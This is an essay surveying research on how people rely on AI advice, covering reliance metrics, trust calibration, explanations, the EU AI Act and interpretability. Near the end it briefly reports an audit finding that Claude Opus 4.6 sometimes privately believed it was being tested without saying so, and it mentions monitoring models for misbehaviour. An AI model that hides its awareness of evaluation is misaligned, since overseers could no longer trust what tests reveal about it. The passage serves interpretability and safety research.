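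Measures that define the mistake the same way can still give different figures if they use different denominators. Clark is right at first but then follows wrong advice in 3 cases. This is 30 percent of the cases where she could have made this mistake. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance divides by all initial disagreements instead, which gives 10 percent.

The traditional view has a practical advantage because it doesn't require a first answer from the person. But every view requires knowing the right answer. As *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) points out, an organisation can directly observe the person's judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision, but has to get the right answer from validation or expert consensus. A hospital could therefore use its own records to calculate how often its doctors switch answers, but would have to wait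 for confirmed diagnoses to find out how often they should have switched.

People also score higher on traditional measures when they follow a good system more often. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75 percent of trials, and the score for appropriate reliance counted trials where participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Someone who always followed the AI would score 75 percent without reading anything. A change to the screen that made people follow the AI more often would also raise the score, even if they got no better at noticing errors. When participants overrode the AI, they added an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. That ratio alone doesn't show how good their judgement was, because overriding at random would add three errors for every one it corrected.

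### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

Brown gets 78 films right and would have got 80 by always following the classifier, which suggests that she relies on it too little. Yet 8 of her 12 mistakes on disputed films come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues noticed this apparent contradiction in published experiments and traced it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which mixes up how often people follow advice with how well they choose when to follow it.

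Guo and colleagues call a person's switch rate her reliance level. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice it allows. If that information is enough to settle every disputed film, the ideal decision-maker gets 90 films right and follows the classifier on 20 of the 30 disagreements. The appropriate reliance level is therefore two-thirds.

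Guo and colleagues divide a person's losses by asking how well the ideal decision-maker would do at the person's own reliance level. Brown switches on 24 films. The best choice of 24 would include all 20 where the classifier is right and only 4 where it is wrong, for a total of 86. Brown therefore loses 4 films by relying at the wrong rate (90 − 86), which they call reliance loss, and 8 by relying in the wrong cases (86 − 78), which they call discrimination loss.

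| | Best possible at her rate | Films lost to the wrong rate | Films lost to the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Brown | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Clark | 89 | 1 | 4 |

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the person and the AI could add over the better of the two alone. Here that is 90 − 80 = 10 films, so Brown's losses become 0.4 and 0.8.

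Correcting only the rate of reliance can reduce accuracy. If Brown learned that the ideal rate was two-thirds and followed the classifier on 20 disagreements chosen at random, her reliance loss would fall to zero, but she would get only about 77 films right. Adams has no discrimination loss because she always follows the classifier, and so has no cases to choose between. Her score therefore doesn't show that she could spot a wrong answer.

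Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal's team suspected that this overreliance was why explanations had not helped. Guo and colleagues found that following the AI too often reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably have done little good.

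The size of that loss depends on how good the ideal decision-maker is. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues assume this decision-maker can learn the best choice for each question from the experiment's own results, which exaggerates what anyone could know in advance. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others, in which people saw a defendant's profile and an AI's advice about the risk of re-arrest. People did better with advice than without it when they gave a probability, but advice made little difference when they answered yes or no. An experiment that recorded only yes-or-no answers would have missed the improvement.

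### Calibrating trust without explaining outputs

Designers can try to improve trust without giving reasons for an output. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) relays several suggestions for reducing excessive trust from research on human-robot teams. Designers can show users the system's record so far, its known limitations or examples of its failures. They can also use alarms that signal how likely a danger is, not just whether there is one.

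The simplest method is to state the system's accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, the people who did best saw the classifier's accuracy next to its answer. According to Guo and colleagues, these people lost about as much by relying at the wrong rate as people who saw heatmaps, but they chose better when to rely. This is surprising, since one accuracy figure for all reviews can't show which answers are wrong. Perhaps people who knew that the classifier was usually right overruled it only when they were very sure, and they may well have been right in those cases.

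Stated accuracy can also mislead. The classifier in the X-ray example is right on 80 percent of films overall, 86 percent of those where the doctor agrees with it, and 67 percent of those where she disagrees. She needs the 67 percent figure most, but a developer can't calculate it without knowing how she reads X-rays. A hospital could calculate it from past cases that its doctors had read without the classifier.

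Users can also learn how much to trust a system from its results. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's record changed how often students followed it only when the students learned the right answers. But a short record is weak evidence. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time will get at least 8 of its first 10 X-ray films right about one time in six, so a doctor could easily mistake it for one that is right 80 percent of the time. In a hospital, doctors may also have to wait weeks for the true diagnosis, or never learn it.

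People aren't very good at keeping track of a system's accuracy in their heads either. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people give feedback to a system whose accuracy never changed. Participants thought the system was getting worse when the task was to find objects in images, and getting better when it was to identify the topic of a text. In the image task, people who corrected the system's mistakes by hand also trusted it less than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. These participants were giving feedback, not receiving it, but the results suggest that showing a running tally of the system's right and wrong answers would be safer than relying on users' impressions.

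Displayed confidence has an advantage over both methods because it varies from case to case. It helped people in the 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy that Dorsch and Deroy cite, but later work is less encouraging. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) says only that a simple confidence indicator "may help people calibrate their reliance". Raees and Papangelis count displays of an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they base this on one 2024 experiment in which people predicted incomes.

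Either result is possible, depending on which films get the low scores. Suppose the classifier shows low confidence on 12 of the 30 disputed films, including 8 of its 10 errors. A doctor who follows it only when its confidence is high gets 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 films right. If the 12 films include only 4 of the errors, the same rule gives her 60 + 12 + 4 = 76, and she would do better to follow the classifier every time. Low confidence could also help with the 10 films on which she and the classifier make the same mistake, since it may be the only thing on the screen that gives her a reason to look again.

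### Evidence counted twice

A doctor and a classifier often look at the same evidence, so a doctor who treats the classifier's output as new evidence can count the same finding twice. Suppose she starts with even odds of pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, and a normal temperature and blood test together divide them by four. The odds are now 0.75 to 1, so she leans towards "clear". The classifier then reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she triples the odds again, they become 2.25 to 1 and she changes her answer.

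Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, the person and the AI each have a number of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the evidence into one total:

total = (weight on own evidence × own evidence) + (weight on AI's evidence × AI's evidence)

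Evidence is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other, and the person gives the answer favoured by the weighted total of her own evidence and the AI's. The ideal weights account for the overlap between the two sets of evidence. Someone who ignores the overlap gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's evidence a weight equal to her trust in the AI, however much of it she has already seen. A trust of 1 means she doesn't discount the AI's evidence at all.

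If the person and the AI have equally good evidence, ignoring the overlap at full trust makes her overconfident but doesn't change her answer, because the ideal weights are also equal. The trouble comes when one of them has better evidence. These figures follow from Kong and colleagues' formula for a doctor who has nine equally useful clues, is right 70 percent of the time alone and ignores any overlap:

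| What the classifier uses | Accuracy with full trust | Accuracy with half trust |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the doctor's own nine clues | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Nine clues the doctor doesn't have | 77.1% | 75.9% |

The doctor would do better alone than with the first classifier, and undertrust partly protects her from counting evidence twice. With the second, undertrust wastes good information. The best level of trust therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how much it adds to what the user already knows. Even trust calibrated exactly to the system's capability could still be too high.

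Kong and colleagues divide the possibilities into three regions: one where the person and the AI do best together, one where the person would do better alone (impairment), and one where the AI would do better alone (automation). A better AI can lower a person's accuracy if she already knows enough of its evidence and ignores the overlap. If she trusts the AI fully, this can happen when she already has more than half of its clues.

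However, double-counting does little harm in this model. The formula implies that a person with full trust never does more than about 1.4 percentage points worse than she would alone. Larger losses require overtrust as well, or something the model leaves out.

Kong and colleagues also applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. GPT-4o would have done better alone than people did with its help. In a simulation, correcting people's trust raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

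These results are much better evidence of undertrust than of double-counting. The people and the AI systems shared relatively little evidence, so Kong and colleagues could estimate trust precisely but could hardly tell whether people had accounted for this overlap.

Even so, the model suggests that developers could train a classifier to notice what doctors tend to miss. A classifier that learns more from the same pool of clues doesn't necessarily overlap less with its users. In the 100-film example, the doctor and the classifier are both wrong on 10 films. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 6. A careful doctor could catch more of the classifier's mistakes if it had the same accuracy but shared fewer of the doctor's blind spots.

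### When users stop saying "I don't know"

All these measures assume that the user gives an answer. A doctor who isn't sure about an X-ray can instead send it to a radiologist, and advice may make her less likely to do this.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, which the researchers had chosen along with the questions so that it would nearly always be wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the shares of questions that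 people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (repeat of 1a with stored AI answers) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (reminder of the stakes at each question) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appears automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

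Without money at stake, people with AI answered about 9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 28 percent for people without it. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people with AI were also more confident (76 against 30 out of 100). The AI's wrong advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right.

Having money at stake made people with access to the AI consult it less often and get more answers right, but it didn't make them say "I don't know" as often as before. In the second experiment, people with AI answered 17 percent of the questions correctly and about 81 percent wrongly, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and they too should have declined to answer more often, since fewer than half of their answers were right.

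Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had little reason to expect that. Under these payments, someone who believes that an AI is right 80 percent of the time would expect to earn more by answering than by declining. On this reading, people's mistake was to overestimate the AI on obscure film details, which is a failure of specificity in Lee and See's sense. The experiments don't show whether people stopped noticing their own ignorance or thought that the AI made up for it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether trust explains the effect, or whether "I don't know" would become as rare with an AI that is usually right.

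People in ChatBench gave good advice too little weight, while these participants relied far too much on bad advice. This may be because people who already have an answer tend to defend it, and people without one accept the advice they are given. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would miss people without an answer, because both measures require an initial answer. An experiment could include them by letting participants decline to answer both before and after seeing the advice, then counting how often those who first declined gave a wrong answer afterwards.

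### When the system is far more accurate than its user

In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system was right on 83 percent of a set of very hard medical cases, compared with 36 percent for general physicians with reference materials. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

A gap this large makes it hard for the physician to improve on the system. If their errors were unrelated, then in 100 such cases the system would be right and the physician wrong about 53 times, and the physician would be right and the system wrong about 6 times. If she overruled the system in half of those 6 cases, she would gain 3 correct diagnoses, but rejecting 3 of the system's 53 correct ones would cancel the gain. In the X-ray example, by contrast, a doctor who resisted half of the wrong advice could reject a quarter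 of the right advice before she did worse than the classifier alone.

The definitions of appropriate reliance conflict over a physician who always follows such a system. She is only as accurate as the system, so she has not achieved complementary performance, and Schemmer and colleagues would not call her reliance appropriate. They mention an older view, from Wang and others in 2008, that people who are right only half the time should always rely on automation that is right 99 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues' definition can accommodate both views because it depends on what the available information allows. If nothing in a case reveals the system's errors, the appropriate reliance level is 100 percent. Guo and colleagues found something close to this in Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little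 from their opinions.

It would also be hard to tell whether a physician was good at overruling the system, because relative self-reliance would depend on about 6 cases in every 100. A hospital would need more than 1,600 cases to collect 100 of those. A physician who nearly always followed the system would get less practice at diagnosis and might lose skill. Raees and Papangelis recommend that experiments measure this loss, which few do.

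A physician may still know things the system doesn't. In simulated cases, she can learn only what the simulation provides, so Microsoft's comparison leaves out anything she would notice at the bedside. Suppose the system's diagnosis depends on a drug listed in the patient's records, but the patient has just told her he stopped taking it a month ago. The system's 83 percent accuracy is then a poor guide to this case, and she has good reason to question the diagnosis, even if she would normally be right less than half as often as the system. She can act on that reason only if she knows the diagnosis depends on the drug.

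## What interpretability should give the user

The doctor whose patient had stopped taking a drug needed to know what one diagnosis depended on. The usual argument for explanations has little to do with needs like hers. The argument is that AI systems should explain themselves because explanations increase trust, trust increases use, and use is good.

Each of these premises is only sometimes true. If an explanation reveals that a pneumonia classifier is responding to a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, users should trust it less. The doctor whose patient was struggling to breathe trusted her classifier and still didn't use it. The crew of the Royal Majesty would have been safer if they had used their navigation system less. Also, if more use were the goal, a made-up reason that persuaded people would be as good as a true one.

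In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what it means to trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, then good test results should be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. Lipton suggested that people ask for interpretability when what developers can measure differs from what matters in practice. For example, a hiring program should make productive, ethical and legal choices, but developers can't easily turn ethics and legality into a number for the program to maximise.

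Jacovi and colleagues replaced the usual argument with a more careful aim. They proposed that an explanation should make a system more trustworthy, increase users' trust in a trustworthy system, or increase their distrust of an untrustworthy one. Each of these is relative to a stated contract, and the resulting trust or distrust should be warranted. An explanation can make a system more trustworthy even though it doesn't change the model's answers. For example, the loan classifier that was no better than a coin toss overall could support good decisions once the officer knew which customers it was right about.

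This aim is an improvement, but it still concerns how much people trust a system. A doctor can trust a system the right amount and still not know on which disputed films to keep her own answer. Researchers have proposed more specific benefits of explanations, and some would help her much more than others.

### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

One proposed benefit is simulatability, which has two meanings. For Lipton, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No doctor could do this with a pneumonia classifier. Even a simple model that multiplied each pixel of a 224-by-224 X-ray by its own weight and added the results would need 50,176 multiplications, or about 14 hours of work at one a second. Lipton therefore denies that linear models and decision trees are always easier to understand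 than neural networks. But a single prediction may be easier to follow than the whole model. For example, a decision tree can have 1,024 endpoints and still need only ten yes-or-no questions to reach any one of them.

Jacovi and colleagues use the word for something less demanding, the ability to predict what a model will output for a particular input. Researchers can test this by showing people new films and asking them to guess the classifier's answers. A doctor with this ability might notice that a software update had changed the classifier's behaviour, but it would do little for her diagnoses. If she could predict the classifier's answers to all 100 films in the earlier example, she still wouldn't know which 80 were right and which 20 were wrong.

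Anticipating the classifier's errors would be more useful. Suppose 10 of the 30 disputed films came from a portable X-ray machine, and the classifier was wrong on 8 of those but on only 2 of the other 20. A doctor who knew this could keep her own answer for the portable films and follow the classifier on the rest. She would get 60 + 8 + 18 = 86 films right, compared with 80 if she always followed the classifier.

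She wouldn't need an explanation for that, because the hospital could find the pattern by counting past errors. Explanations are more valuable when test results hide the error. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and others that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so a test on similar records would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. Anyone with medical training who saw that asthma lowered the model's risk estimate would have had a reason to object before the hospital used it.

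Lipton also points out that it matters whether a model makes the same errors as people. A hospital loses no accuracy by handing the task to a classifier that is wrong only where doctors are wrong too, but human supervision could still help if the classifier misreads films that doctors read correctly. In the 100-film example, the doctor would read 10 of the classifier's 20 errors correctly, so an explanation that helped her recognise them could add up to 10 correct readings.

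### Checking an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify whether an answer is correct. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system says only that there is a way through, a person who doubts it would have to solve the maze to find out. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

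When people can easily check an AI's answers, even a poor system can help. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible categories in which the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations always let people tell when it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would accept the AI's 10 right answers in every 100 and solve the other 90, getting 72 of them right. Together they would get 82 right, more than either would alone.

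Small changes to a task can remove this benefit. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, a drawing of the path to one exit isn't enough, because the person would have to compare the shortest paths to all three. Even in the original maze, only one of the two answers is easy to check. A path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but there could still be another way through.

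Some X-ray findings resemble the maze. If the classifier reports a collapsed lung and traces the faint line of the lung's edge, a doctor may be able to confirm it in seconds. If it reports no collapsed lung, it has no line to trace, and the doctor has to search the whole film.

Pneumonia is harder to check. Suppose a heatmap highlights a shadow at the base of the left lung. The doctor can see the shadow, but it could be fluid from a failing heart, and the film may not contain enough information to settle the question. If it is fluid, Fok and Weld would call pneumonia a plausible but wrong answer. They also warn about answers that are right for the wrong reason. If the heatmap highlights a marker in the corner, the doctor knows the classifier had no good grounds for its answer, but the patient may have pneumonia anyway. The doctor still has to read the film from scratch, so the explanation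 saves her no time.

An explanation can be useful without settling the question. Fok and Weld think a drawing of 90 percent of the path through a maze might be enough, since it would leave so little to check. A classifier could similarly save a doctor time by showing last year's film beside today's, with the same area outlined in both. She would still have to judge whether a shadow was new, but she wouldn't have to find the old film or the right place on it.

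### Information the answer leaves out

Lipton compares a prediction given without an explanation to a terse answer from a PhD adviser. A student asks where to submit a paper, and the adviser names one conference. The advice may be good, but the student can't combine it with what she knows about the paper because she doesn't know what the advice was based on.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) presents a way to measure how much such information could help. Like the 2024 framework for measuring reliance that Guo and Hullman worked on, it compares people with an ideal decision-maker. It measures how much better this decision-maker does with information about individual cases than without it, how much of that gain people achieve on their own, and how much they improve when they see an explanation.

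Their medical example is deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Without further information, the best choice is to perform no biopsies, which averages 0.5, because performing 100 would average 0.4. Then suppose X-rays divide the patients into two groups of 50, with 35 patients who have the disease in the first and 5 in the second. Performing biopsies on the first group scores 35 points and leaving the second alone scores 25, so the average rises to 0.6 and the X-rays are worth 0.1 per patient.

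Guo, Ustun and Hullman used real hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate this value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information. They also measured how much an ideal decision-maker could achieve with only the explanation. Similar cases were worth more than feature attributions from LIME and SHAP, but all of them were worth much less than 0.12, so even the best of these explanations would not replace reading the X-ray. To estimate what doctors already know, the researchers applied rules to written radiology reports and treated the results as doctors' decisions, so that part of the analysis is less certain.

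Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that explanations can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the input. A program computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation can't add information about the patient. Explanations can help real people, who miss information or use it badly. For example, a doctor who learns that the classifier reported pneumonia because of a shadow she has already considered can avoid counting the shadow twice.

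The proof assumes that the user has all the information the classifier used, which may not be true in a hospital. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient won't have read ten years of records, so she may first learn of a drug in those records from an explanation that mentions it. The explanation may also show her that something she already knows is relevant, such as that the patient no longer takes the drug.

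Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that Fok and Weld are wrong to make verification the test of a useful explanation. Information that reveals little about the right answer can still help people use what they know, for instance by showing them that the model is unreliable. The drug example supports this, because the doctor learns that the diagnosis has a weak basis without learning whether it is correct. But Fok and Weld could reply that she now has to make the diagnosis herself. If she would be right much less often than the system, having a good reason to doubt its diagnosis may not improve her decisions.

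### Evidence for and against each option

All these explanations begin with the classifier's answer. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed that systems should stop recommending an answer and instead help people evaluate the possibilities. Fok and Weld describe these "evaluative" systems as presenting evidence for or against several options, so that the person has to stay active in making the decision.

If an X-ray shows a shadow at the base of the left lung, the screen might list the shadow as evidence for pneumonia, and the patient's normal temperature and an identical shadow on last year's film as evidence against it. It might also list the enlarged heart as evidence for heart failure. This could help even with the 10 films that the doctor and the classifier both get wrong, because evidence against their shared answer might make the doctor look again.

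Weighing the evidence herself would take the doctor more time and effort, as Fok and Weld note. She could also lose information, because the classifier's answer is often useful even without reasons. In the 100-film example, the classifier gets 80 films right and the doctor 70. If the hospital replaced the answer with lists of evidence, the lists would have to help her get more than 10 additional films right before she did better than by following the classifier. Even with evidence listed for several options, she may not weigh it fairly, since she may notice mainly what supports her first impression.

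### Grounds to contest a decision

A person may want an explanation in order to challenge a decision. According to Lipton, the explanation must then give clear reasoning based on claims that could be proved false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. A loan applicant who learns that the bank counted a late payment in March can produce a receipt showing that she paid on time. If the bank tells her only that her score was 0.31, she has nothing to dispute.

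*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) discusses NarxCare, a program many American doctors use to score patients' risk of misusing or being addicted to pain medication. The score can affect whether a doctor believes a patient who says she is in pain. Insisting that she is telling the truth is unlikely to help once the score has led the doctor to doubt her honesty. She needs to know which prescriptions or other records raised her score, so that she can correct any mistakes and explain the rest.

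In the X-ray example, a patient who is told "pneumonia because of a shadow at the base of the left lung" can ask another radiologist to check that shadow, while a patient who is told "pneumonia, 0.88" can only ask for a second reading of the whole film.

Explanations that help people correct mistakes can also help them manipulate the system. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, a factor in American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits without spending more. Their scores rise although they are no better able to repay a loan. A bank that explains its decisions in detail may therefore make its classifier less accurate, particularly if the classifier relies on factors that applicants can change without changing their risk.

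### When an explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, whether the user can check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, if a system says there is a path through a maze and shows a valid one, it doesn't matter whether it found the path before answering or drew it afterwards.

Someone contesting a decision needs to know the real reason for it. Lipton cites reports that American universities have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when these disguised racial or gender discrimination. In such a case, a rejected applicant who proved that she was a good leader would not have addressed the reason for her rejection. Lipton warns that developers who train systems to give explanations people like could, deliberately or not, make those explanations similarly misleading.

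| What the person wants to do | Does the explanation have to be faithful? | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the classifier's output | No, a simpler model that gives the same answers may be enough | New cases that resemble those on which the two models agree |
| Anticipate errors that tests have missed | Yes | Enough knowledge to recognise a bad reason |
| Check an answer | No | A task in which checking is easier than starting again |
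| Learn what an answer depended on | Yes | Something relevant that the classifier doesn't know |
| Weigh the evidence for each option | No, but the evidence has to be true of the patient | Time, and a willingness to change her mind |
| Contest a decision | Yes | Someone with the power to change it |

Faithfulness is not enough for any of these purposes. A complete list of a large linear model's weights is perfectly faithful, but Fok and Weld point out that nobody could use it to check an answer. Individual weights can also mislead people. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Vaccinated people may get flu more often only because doctors vaccinate those most at risk. A positive weight would faithfully describe the model's calculation, but a patient who took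 it as medical advice might refuse a vaccine that would protect her.

### Users, decision subjects, auditors and developers

A heatmap that highlights the marker in the corner of an X-ray may be very useful to a developer, because it reveals a fault that could affect thousands of X-rays. The developer has time to investigate and can look inside the model and retrain it. The same heatmap is a nuisance to a doctor with a patient waiting, who has to read the X-ray again and can only accept or reject the model's answer.

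Auditors need evidence about many cases, because a single explanation can't show whether a classifier treats men and women equally well. They may also need to know what information the classifier uses, since a hospital or bank could break the law by using certain information even if the results were accurate. Decision subjects care mainly about their own case, usually after the decision. They often lack the training to judge a technical explanation, but they know their own lives best and may be the first to notice a mistake in the data.

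Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

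Neither article requires a heatmap or an account of the model's reasoning for every output. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only where applicable. Suppose a provider told the children's doctor in the earlier example that its classifier was right on only 55 of 100 children's films. That is the kind of information Article 13 covers, and it would probably help her more than any heatmap.

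Article 86 lets decision subjects ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and excludes those for critical infrastructure. A classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on the list, so a patient with a wrong X-ray result might have no right to an explanation under this article, although a rejected loan applicant does.

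The Act as passed applies Article 86 from August 2026, along with Articles 13 and 14 for the listed uses. For AI in products such as medical devices, it applies Articles 13 and 14 from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Hospitals and banks therefore shouldn't assume the original dates still hold.

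### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think a system with a proven record doesn't need to be explainable. Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. London thought hospitals should likewise care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. *Trust in AI* (2022) makes a stronger claim in its full title, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with the system as a black box is both.

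Durán and Pozzi compare the demand for transparency with computational reliabilism, a broader version of London's view that Durán helped to develop. On this view, people can have good grounds for believing an AI system's outputs even though they can't follow how the system reaches them. The grounds are signs of reliability, which come in three kinds. The first is technical robustness, for instance when a pneumonia classifier stays accurate on X-rays from a new scanner. The second is whether the developers' methods fit established scientific practice with computers. The third is social, and comes from how a scientific community examines results and comes to accept them.

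This view has a lot in its favour. It sets no higher standard for machines than people set for each other, since, as Lipton says, humans aren't transparent in any of the ways researchers want models to be. It also doesn't require giving up accuracy for a simpler model. Lipton worried that developers who built transparent models to win doctors' trust might hold back improvements in health care.

But the comparison with aspirin has a weakness. Trials of aspirin tested what happened when people took it. A classifier's test results usually show how often its answers match the labels, not what happens when a hospital acts on them. The asthma model would have matched the labels well and still harmed patients. A doctor could have found the problem by looking at what the model had learned. London could reply that the model needed a proper trial instead, and a trial would have been better evidence,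 but it would have exposed patients to the risk.

A record of past accuracy also doesn't help users do better than the system. Fok and Weld point out that someone who defers to the AI because it has been right more often in the past can never outperform the AI alone. To do better, a doctor needs information that differs from one film to the next. An explanation could provide this, but so could a confidence score or knowing which machine took the film, so the objection is to relying on the overall record, not to reliabilism itself.

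Reliabilism has less to offer decision subjects. A bank may have excellent evidence that its classifier is right about 95 percent of applicants, but someone who thinks she is among the other 5 percent can't use that evidence to prove it. She needs to know which facts the bank based its decision on. If she could get those facts and have a person reconsider her case, she might not need to know how the classifier combined them.

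### What research on a model's internals can offer

One way to get faithful explanations is to study what happens inside a model. A neural network processes an input by computing lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Most of this work is now on large language models, which can also classify images and give reasons for their answers.

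*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to turn activations into text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstructions, so the first learns to write descriptions that preserve the activation's information. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so.

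A doctor might like to read such a description of her classifier's activations, but she couldn't tell whether it was true. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, which takes expertise, time and access to the model.

Researchers at the leading companies have also become less ambitious. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, and now gives more attention to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including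 monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss signs of trouble. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect activations directly.

Some researchers are still optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could understand in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the network's design make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. If medical classifiers are similarly interpretable,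 experts could check much more directly whether one responds to lungs or to hospital markers. Doctors would still have trouble diagnosing pneumonia, because a neuron that clearly responds to fluid at the base of the lung doesn't reveal whether the fluid comes from an infection or a failing heart.

Finding relevant information inside a model is also easier than getting people to use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested explanations for an auditor who has to judge whether a model learned from toxic comments. Each explanation listed the most important features another program had found in the model's activations. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor would need. But when a language model played the auditor, three features raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. Human experts might do better, but a doctor with no training in machine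 learning probably wouldn't.

Users may therefore benefit from this research mainly through an expert's verdict. An expert could examine a pneumonia classifier and report that it ignores hospital markers but responds to chest tubes, which patients often have only after diagnosis. Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion as a source of extrinsic trust, so a doctor using the classifier wouldn't have to follow the analysis. The expert should state which contract the verdict covers and which version of the model it applies to, because retraining could make the verdict out of date.

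Someone also has to check the expert. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients could have avoided her without understanding psychiatry, but only if somebody had verified her degree. A company that examines its own classifier knows the model best and has the most to gain from a favourable verdict, so hospitals would have good reason to want an outside opinion. Even a sound verdict would mostly help them decide whether to buy the classifier and which patients to use it for. The doctor would still need information about each of her 30 disputed films.

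## What explanations do to reliance in experiments

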